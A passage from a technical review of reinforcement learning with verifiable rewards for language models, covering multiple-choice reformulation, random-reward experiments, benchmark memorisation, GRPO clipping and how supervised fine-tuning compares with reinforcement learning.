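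Training on the original multiple-choice questions raised scores on tests with options and lowered them on the rewritten tests. Training on rewritten questions did about as well on the tests with options and much better on the rewritten ones. The paper's headline gain of about six points is the improvement over the untrained models. The advantage over multiple-choice training is larger, at 8.3 points for the smaller model and 9.3 for the larger one.

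These results are more consistent with the earlier experiments than they first seem. Removing options from the training questions made little consistent difference in NVIDIA's mixtures or in Guo and colleagues' medical experiments, but most or all of the tests used there were multiple-choice. The training format also made little difference here on multiple-choice tests. A developer who uses only such tests could easily miss the effect on open-ended answers.

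The size of that effect is harder to judge, because the same procedure rewrote both the training questions and the tests. A model trained on ReVeL's questions has been trained to write pairs of numbers separated by commas and lists of "True" and "False". On EMMA, where half the questions need such lists, the smaller model's score rose from 5.7% to 18.6%. This rise accounts for nearly half of the smaller model's average gain over the untrained model. Adding ordinary open-ended questions to the rewritten ones slightly lowered the scores, which also suggests that practice with ReVeL's formats mattered.

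The evidence that multiple-choice training harms open-ended answers is mixed. Liu and colleagues also ran a simpler test by deleting the options from questions that still made sense without them. Multiple-choice training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MMMU questions from 21.4% to 17.1%, but its score on MMLU-Pro fell by only 0.6 points, and the smaller model lost less than 1 point on both tests. The larger losses in the main comparison may partly occur because the models continue to box letters after multiple-choice training, which might also explain the low mathematics scores in NVIDIA's run on the MMLU set. Adding the existing open-ended questions to the training brought both models back to slightly above their starting scores, so developers can probably prevent most of the harm without rewriting any questions.

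### Turning writing into a choice

Rewriting works only when the question has a correct answer. For creative writing and similar tasks, the Seed team trained a separate reward model to judge which of two responses was better. In *Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead had the model being trained make that judgement. This team worked at Baidu and Nankai University and is separate from the Med-RLVR team. They call the conversion to multiple choice Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation (VMR), and training with it VMR-RLVR.

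The method starts from preference data, in which each request comes with a preferred response and a rejected one. Suppose someone asks for a two-sentence note apologising to a neighbour for a noisy party. The preferred response apologises and promises to finish earlier next time, in two sentences. The rejected one takes six sentences and blames the guests. The trainer shows the model the request and both notes, labelled A and B in random order, and in this example the preferred note is B.

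The model reasons about the two notes and names a letter, without writing a note of its own, and a program compares that letter with the recorded preference. If the model chooses B more often in rollouts where it notices the two-sentence limit, GRPO makes such reasoning more likely.

The problems with guessing described earlier are worst when there are only two options. Zhang and colleagues filtered out pairs on which the model already chose correctly more than 85% of the time. This removes easy pairs but keeps pairs whose two responses are equally good, since a model would split its choices evenly on those, as it would on a hard but meaningful comparison. The answer key also records a preference rather than a fact, so reasonable people might disagree with it.

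### Did choosing improve writing?

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason at length. They mixed the choices with ordinary writing and conversation prompts, for which a reward model scored the responses. In the revised version of their paper, the model averaged 40.76 on seven benchmarks, 3.29 points higher than the 37.47 it reached after reinforcement learning with a reward model alone.

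The first version, from November 2025, emphasised a gain of 5.99 points over the untrained model across eight benchmarks. The gain over reward-model training was smaller, at 2.41 points. More than half of that came from AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares each response with one from a reference model. The AlpacaEval score rose from 28.78 to 39.41, while the average gain on the other seven benchmarks was 1.2 points. Three of those seven test whether a model follows precise instructions, and their scores rose by 0.9 to 1.7 points.

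The 3.29 points are also more than the choice format itself added, because the model trained with it was given more prompts than the reward-model version. When both models were trained on the same prompts, the gap in the revised paper was 1.75 points. With a starting model that doesn't reason before responding, the gain was only 0.50 points.

The method seems to make reasoning shorter. On AlpacaEval, in the first version, the model wrote an average of 401 words of reasoning before each response, compared with 554 after reward-model training. The responses were almost equally long, at 329 and 326 words, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding longer answers. But in the revised experiments, responses became drastically shorter when training left out the prompts scored by a reward model, probably because a model trained only on multiple-choice questions never has to write more than a letter after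 its reasoning. Including a small share of ordinary writing prompts prevented this.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

The VMR result suggests that rewards from an automatic checker can improve writing, but a controlled study from May 2026, *Where and What to Reward?*, suggests otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time and separately varied where the prompts came from and what scored the responses.

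The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web in many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests. For the first two kinds, a verifier could compare the final answer with a reference answer, using a fixed rule for mathematics and a small language model for the web questions. The alternative was a reward model, which scored the whole response without a reference answer.

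Some of these verifiable prompts are not multiple-choice questions. The mathematics problems ask for a worked-out answer, such as the probability that a random four-digit number is odd, and a sample web question asks for the work done by friction on a sliding mass. The study therefore tests rewards for correct answers in general and can't isolate the effect of giving the model answer options.

In the table, MATH-500 covers mathematics and HumanEval covers programming. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, measures how often a judge prefers the model's response to one from an older GPT-4 model.

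| Prompts | Scored by | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

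Mathematics and programming improved by similar amounts in every run, but conversation scores differed far more. Training with the verifier brought the AlpacaEval score to 35.1% at most, while training with the reward model on chat prompts brought it to 61.2%. Repeating one of the mixed runs with another random seed changed its AlpacaEval score by 1.5 points, so the 26-point gap is very unlikely to be chance.

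With the verifier and mathematics prompts, the AlpacaEval score rose to 27.2% after five passes through the data and to 29.9% after fifteen. With web questions, it was still rising slowly at the end of training, but more of them probably wouldn't have closed the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many web questions with the same verifier, scored 30.3%.

The verifier's gains in conversation may come mostly from teaching a base model to behave like an assistant. Before training, a quarter of the model's responses on Arena-Hard ran to the length limit. After training on mathematics with the verifier, 3% did. When the researchers started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 20.8% to about 23% and left the Arena-Hard score almost unchanged. The reward model with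 chat prompts raised the two scores to 35.1% and 45.9% respectively.

The reward model has an advantage on these tests because it was trained on human preferences, which the judges are also meant to reflect. A verifier doesn't reward a clear explanation or a suitable tone. However, another judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, produced the same ranking with lower scores, giving the chat run 21.9% on AlpacaEval and the verifier runs 8.9% and 11.4%. Length doesn't explain the gap either, since AlpacaEval's score adjusts for it.

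When the researchers applied the two rewards one after the other, the order affected the results. Training on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model gave the best MATH-500 score of all the 4-billion-parameter runs, 83.2%. In the reverse order, the mathematics stage cut the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%, though the Arena-Hard score did not fall.

### Judging an answer and writing one

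Both findings can hold because the two checkers reward different things. In *Where and What to Reward?*, the verifier rewards a correct final answer. In VMR-RLVR, the program also compares a short answer with a key, but the key records which response someone preferred. The correct letter therefore reflects tone, relevance and instruction following, unlike the answer to a mathematics problem. For conversation, the content of the answer key may matter more than whether a rule or a reward model applies it.

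The tasks also differ, because the model has to produce an answer to a mathematics problem, while in VMR it judges two existing answers. Someone can become a better judge of apology notes without learning to write one. Skill at judging would carry over to writing if the model used it on its own work, for example by considering possible openings while it reasons and dropping the weak ones. The much smaller gain for a starting model that doesn't reason first fits this explanation, although the two starting models may differ in other ways.

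Neither reward directly trains the model to check its own answer. The two notes in the example differ in obvious ways, and the task implies that one is better. When the model checks its own draft, it has no second version for comparison and no indication that a better one exists. Zhang and colleagues could test the link between judging and writing by measuring how well the model judges new pairs of responses at several points in training. The explanation would be more credible if judging improved before writing did, and if the runs with the largest gains in one also had the largest gains in the other.

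VMR-RLVR also kept a reward model for part of its training, so it isn't a test of verifiers alone. The May 2026 study included a run on a similar mixture, with half mathematics problems scored by the verifier and half chat prompts scored by the reward model, which reached 46.5% on AlpacaEval. A run on about 3,000 chat prompts alone reached 46.4% in half as many steps. The mathematics problems thus seem to have added little to conversation, whereas choosing between responses apparently added something in VMR-RLVR. Researchers could test whether the choice format or the preferences in the answer key made the difference by training one model to choose between two solutions to a mathematics problem and another to choose between two replies to a chat request.

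*CapRL*, a method for training models to describe images, avoids the gap between judging answers and writing them. The model writes a caption, and a second model that can't see the image answers multiple-choice questions using only the caption. The second model's accuracy is the reward for the caption, so the answers can still be checked automatically, but the first model is rewarded for its own open-ended writing. Weak distractors would still be a problem, because the second model could answer some questions correctly whatever the caption said.

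## How much the reward teaches and how much the model already had

Some of the gains described so far look too large or too quick to come from new knowledge. AlphaMed made most of its progress from training on 1,200 exam questions, and training on puzzles about liars made another model better at mathematics. One explanation is that the reward mostly draws out what the model already learned in pre-training. Researchers have tested this idea almost entirely on mathematics problems, and only some of their conclusions carry over to multiple-choice questions.

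### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with several rewards. One reward was random, with each response equally likely to receive 1 or 0. (The title uses "spurious" more broadly than above, for any reward with little connection to correctness.) Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

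| What earned the reward | Change on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter version also improved with random rewards, but more slowly. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models generally stayed about the same or got worse when the reward had little to do with correctness. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data had been collected, the rewards that didn't use the correct answer changed even Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

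Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code more often. Before training, it already did so in 65% of its responses, although it had no way to run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, nearly half of the gain.

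They also tested the habit without training, by making the model begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the habit doesn't help every model.

### An update that should average zero

If a coin toss decides the reward, a good response is as likely to get a negative advantage as a positive one, so the rewards should not push the model in any direction on average. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues make this argument and conclude that the gains from random rewards come from details of the algorithm. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model with four algorithms. Under RLoo and REBEL, which are designed to follow the direction that raises expected reward, accuracy stayed flat with random rewards and rose only with correct ones. Under PPO and GRPO, random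 rewards changed accuracy considerably in both directions, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another.

The next experiment used a toy task without language, in which two choices gave the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever choice was more likely at the start, while a plain policy-gradient algorithm showed no such bias.

Clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update, could produce this drift. With a common setting, GRPO stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once that probability has grown by 20%. A token with a probability of 5% reaches the limit at 6%, but a token at 85% can never reach it, because the limit would be 102%. Clipping therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable improvement, though some runs still improved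 by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. Their Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Random rewards also helped a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training broke down around step 150.

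They argue that mislabelled responses do less harm to a more accurate model. But in their formulas, random rewards produce zero average push towards correct responses, however accurate the model is. The argument may explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their accuracy rises.

Mao, Yu and colleagues looked instead at what the model had learned beforehand in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). They compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more high-quality and task-focused text. They trained both versions on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses, and then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems.

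| Version being trained | Score before | Average gain, responses from the earlier version | Average gain, responses from the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 2.5% | +0.6 | +2.9 |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | +13.7 |

The best single run took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the averages are a better guide. Even they may overstate the benefit of random rewards, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so random changes to the model could raise the average. That doesn't easily explain why the earlier version, which started even lower, gained so little from the same responses and rewards. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version had abilities it wasn't yet using.

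Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a mathematics problem was kept, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without it, no score exceeded 23%. The successful run never trained on a real question, so it can't have learned mathematics from the questions or the reward.

*Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of unreliable rewards, treats the cause as an open question. Whatever the cause, a Qwen model's improvement in mathematics is weak evidence that it learned anything from the answer key, unless a run with random rewards does clearly worse.

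A random-reward control would also be useful for exam questions. Med-RLVR and most of the models trained on belief questions started from Qwen2.5, though not from the mathematics version that responded most strongly to random rewards. AlphaMed started from Llama, so a similar response is less likely to explain its gains. If training with random rewards raised the score on MedQA, the gain couldn't come from the medical content of the answer key, and would more likely come from a change in layout or in how the model approaches a question.

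### Test questions in the training data

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had already seen some of the tests. They gave each model the first 60% of each problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC competition problems | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
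| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question, which is about powers of 2, and gave the right answer, 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only 60% of each problem's text. It's hard to see how a model could do either unless the problems were in its training data.

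Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions at random to test whether random rewards work on problems the model can't have memorised. Correct rewards, which here gave partial credit for close answers, steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. They conclude that random rewards help on MATH-500 by bringing out memorised answers. Mao and colleagues' gains on newly generated problems suggest that memorisation isn't the whole explanation, at least for OLMo.

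The measured gain also depends on the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen mathematics model, before this training, scored much higher without the standard chat template, and that much of its apparent gain from training only returned it to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found similar discrepancies.

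Among the multiple-choice studies, the contamination most clearly affects NVIDIA's CrossThink experiments, which trained Qwen2.5-7B and used MATH-500 and AMC problems as their only mathematics tests. Some of the large MATH-500 gain from training on general questions alone could be recall. Comparisons between mixtures are safer, because they all used the same starting model and tests. The model had probably memorised some of these problems, so the collapse after training on the MMLU set looks even more like an answering habit. Two of the later experiments on mixing tasks and rewards used Qwen3 and MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in Qwen3.

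The audit covered only mathematics tests. MedQA has been public since 2020, so memorisation may inflate medical scores too. Researchers could check by giving a model the first 60% of each patient case and seeing whether it reproduces the rest. A model can't have memorised the exact wording of belief stories newly generated by a script, but it may still know the template.

### Reweighting what is already there

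In October 2025, Ni, Tan and colleagues, in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, offered a mathematical reason why reinforcement learning might only draw out existing abilities. They start from the objective that GRPO approximates, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. For each question, the best possible solution multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by the same factor and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the base model answers correctly with probability $Q$, the ideal trained model does so with probability

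$$\frac{aQ}{(1-Q)+aQ}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

Take the pregnancy question again, and suppose that the base model chooses ampicillin (A) 60% of the time, nitrofurantoin (E) 20% of the time, and the other options 20% of the time. Let $a$ be 9. Training multiplies the 20 for E by 9, giving 180, and leaves the other 80 alone. The new probability of E is 180/260, or 69%. If the base model never chose E, training would multiply 0 by 9, and the probability would stay at 0. Other starting points give these results:

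| Chance of a correct answer before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 8% | 7 |
| 25% | 75% | 50 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

With this value of $a$, the gain is largest at a success rate of exactly 25%, which is what random guessing among four options gives. The zero case hardly matters in multiple-choice training, because a model gives nearly every letter some probability. The limit applies more to the reasoning, because a model may never produce a particular sound argument.

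The formula also implies that reweighting can't improve the reasoning behind correct answers. Sound and flawed responses that end in E get the same reward, so the formula multiplies both by 9 and their ratio stays the same. In Schumann and Riezler's results, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning hardly changed on MATH, which fits the formula, but rose clearly on AQuA. The formula treats every question separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on one question can improve the reasoning on another.

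For the same reason, an answer with almost no chance on one question may become likely after training on others. The mathematical limit is also weak at the settings developers use. In their tests on existing models, Ni and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.005, which makes $a$ about $10^{87}$. At that value, the ideal solution would raise almost any probability above zero to nearly 100%. In practice, training fails when the model never happens to write a correct response, because there is then nothing to reward. *On the Limits of RLVR* presents a separate proof and claims, more cautiously, that this kind of training mostly keeps to solutions the base model can already produce.

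### Models trained from scratch

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data went into pre-training Qwen or Llama, so Ni and colleagues trained their own transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch. Most had about 45 million parameters. The team trained each one first on 67 million artificial examples, then on 2,000 SFT examples and 1,000 GRPO questions.

The tasks applied operations to short strings of characters. One operation replaces each character using a fixed table, so TSKE3 becomes 4EUOT. Another moves the first character to the end, so TSKE3 becomes SKE3T. When pre-training included each operation only on its own, the models scored 0% on questions that combined the two, and GRPO didn't help. When combined questions made up 2.5% of pre-training, the models already scored 75% before GRPO. GRPO then added up to 10 points for one order of the operations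 and up to 6 for the other.

The models also learned to apply the replacement several times in a row. Those that had seen only one or two replacements couldn't do three, with or without GRPO. When pre-training included questions with three replacements, GRPO raised accuracy by 8 to 39 points, and the gain grew with the share of such questions.

Models pre-trained on two and three replacements complicate the argument. They scored 0% on questions with only one replacement, yet GRPO on one-step questions raised their accuracy by about 6 percentage points. A single replacement is part of the longer tasks, so the models presumably already had a chance of answering correctly that was too small for the test to detect.

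These experiments show how much GRPO can depend on pre-training, but the models were tiny and the GRPO stage lasted only 60 steps, so we can't infer from them what a large model could discover in a much longer run.

Ni and colleagues also ran GRPO on existing models, using some multiple-choice data. After 30 steps, Qwen2.5-7B had gained 31.2 points in mathematics, 23.7 on everyday-knowledge questions, 10.5 on MedMCQA and 5.2 on questions about drugs. The gains were larger on tasks whose text the model predicted better, which they take as a sign of more exposure to similar material in pre-training. With four tasks, this order had a 1 in 24 chance of arising at random, but the tasks also differ in format and difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had almost the reverse pattern, gaining 16.7 points on the drug questions and 1.4 in mathematics.

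### What a base model can do with many attempts

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should match the trained model if given more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. During training, single-attempt accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. With enough attempts, the base model solved more questions than the trained one. Training had made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

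Pass@k is almost useless for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 16 attempts. Any comparison of the base and trained models would have to check the reasoning as well. Lucky answers can also mislead in mathematics, but when Wen and colleagues counted only responses with sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model.

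*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports parts of both positions. It examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only after training. But the base model could already solve all 29 when given up to 64 attempts, and it was right on 23.5% of single attempts. In the same study, short training mainly improved the format of the answers, and longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

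In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues at Meituan (2026) tried to locate the decisions that training changes. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from the AIME competition, on which reinforcement learning had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The untrained model wrote the responses, but the researchers replaced its preferred next token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. They replaced about 4% of tokens this way and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the first word to be "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone recovered 35% of the gain.

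This is good evidence that the untrained model could carry out most of the work once the trained model had made certain choices. But the responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% means the trained model supplied roughly 250 tokens per response, spread over the whole argument. When the untrained model used its own preferred token at such points, after the same opening, accuracy was only 14.7%. The untrained model often failed to choose the right next step, which is a large part of solving a problem.

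The hybrid also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the fully trained model. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may therefore be an avoidable side effect of how training concentrates on a few kinds of response.

Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's limits under the right conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports gains in pass@128 when pre-training had covered a task only thinly and the training questions were just beyond what the model could reliably do. On tasks the model already handled well, the base model matched the trained one when given extra attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can exceed the base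 model's limits, and a 2026 survey, *Beyond the Black Box*, describes long runs with periodic resets that led models to new strategies. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment also suggests this, because the model trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which tasks are used and how much training is done. Exam questions resemble the tasks that pretraining covers well, since pretraining text includes a great deal of medicine and general knowledge. Rewarding the correct letter can teach a model to use that knowledge better, but the reward contains far too little information to teach a new field of medicine.

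### Does SFT memorise and reinforcement learning generalise?

If reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its base version, it might also preserve abilities that other training destroys. This would help explain the popular slogan that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) memorises while reinforcement learning generalises, which comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues.

In July 2025, Huan, Li and colleagues tested whether training on mathematics improves a model's other abilities in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 47,000 mathematics examples, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions. The model trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while the SFT model tended to lose general abilities. SFT also changed the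 model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

The two methods differed in their training data as well as the reward. SFT trained the model on solutions from a larger model, while reinforcement learning trained it on its own responses. Copying another model's style requires larger changes, which might cause the forgetting whether or not there is a reward. The study is therefore good evidence about the two methods as developers commonly use them, but weaker evidence that the reward makes training generalise.

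In September 2025, Jin, Luan and colleagues questioned the slogan more directly in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. They used a card game in which a model must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. With a king, a jack and two fives, for example, 5 × 5 − 10 ÷ 10 makes 24 in training, but the test requires a different solution, such as 13 + 11 + 5 − 5.

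During SFT, performance under the new rule rose at first and then fell, although the model kept improving on the training rule. Reinforcement learning afterwards recovered much of the loss but didn't make the model fundamentally better than it had been early in SFT. If SFT had gone on for too long or stopped too soon, reinforcement learning couldn't make up for it. A developer who compares only the end of SFT with the end of reinforcement learning would credit the reward with an ability the model already had early in SFT.

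Recon, the economics model, may be a small example of this, since five of the 12 equilibria that its GRPO stage added only restored what had been lost during SFT in particular games. The numbers are too small to prove this, but testing checkpoints from several stages of SFT would show whether stopping SFT earlier would have done as well.

For multiple-choice questions, the slogan fits some kinds of SFT better than others. In the medical experiments, SFT on bare answers transferred worse than reinforcement learning, but SFT on written reasoning could match it. The content of the training text seems to matter at least as much as the choice of method. A fairer comparison would run SFT on a model's own responses to exam questions, keeping only those with the right letter. Both methods would then use the same model's writing and the same answer key. If reinforcement learning still did better on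 new subjects, the likely reason would be how it uses the reward.
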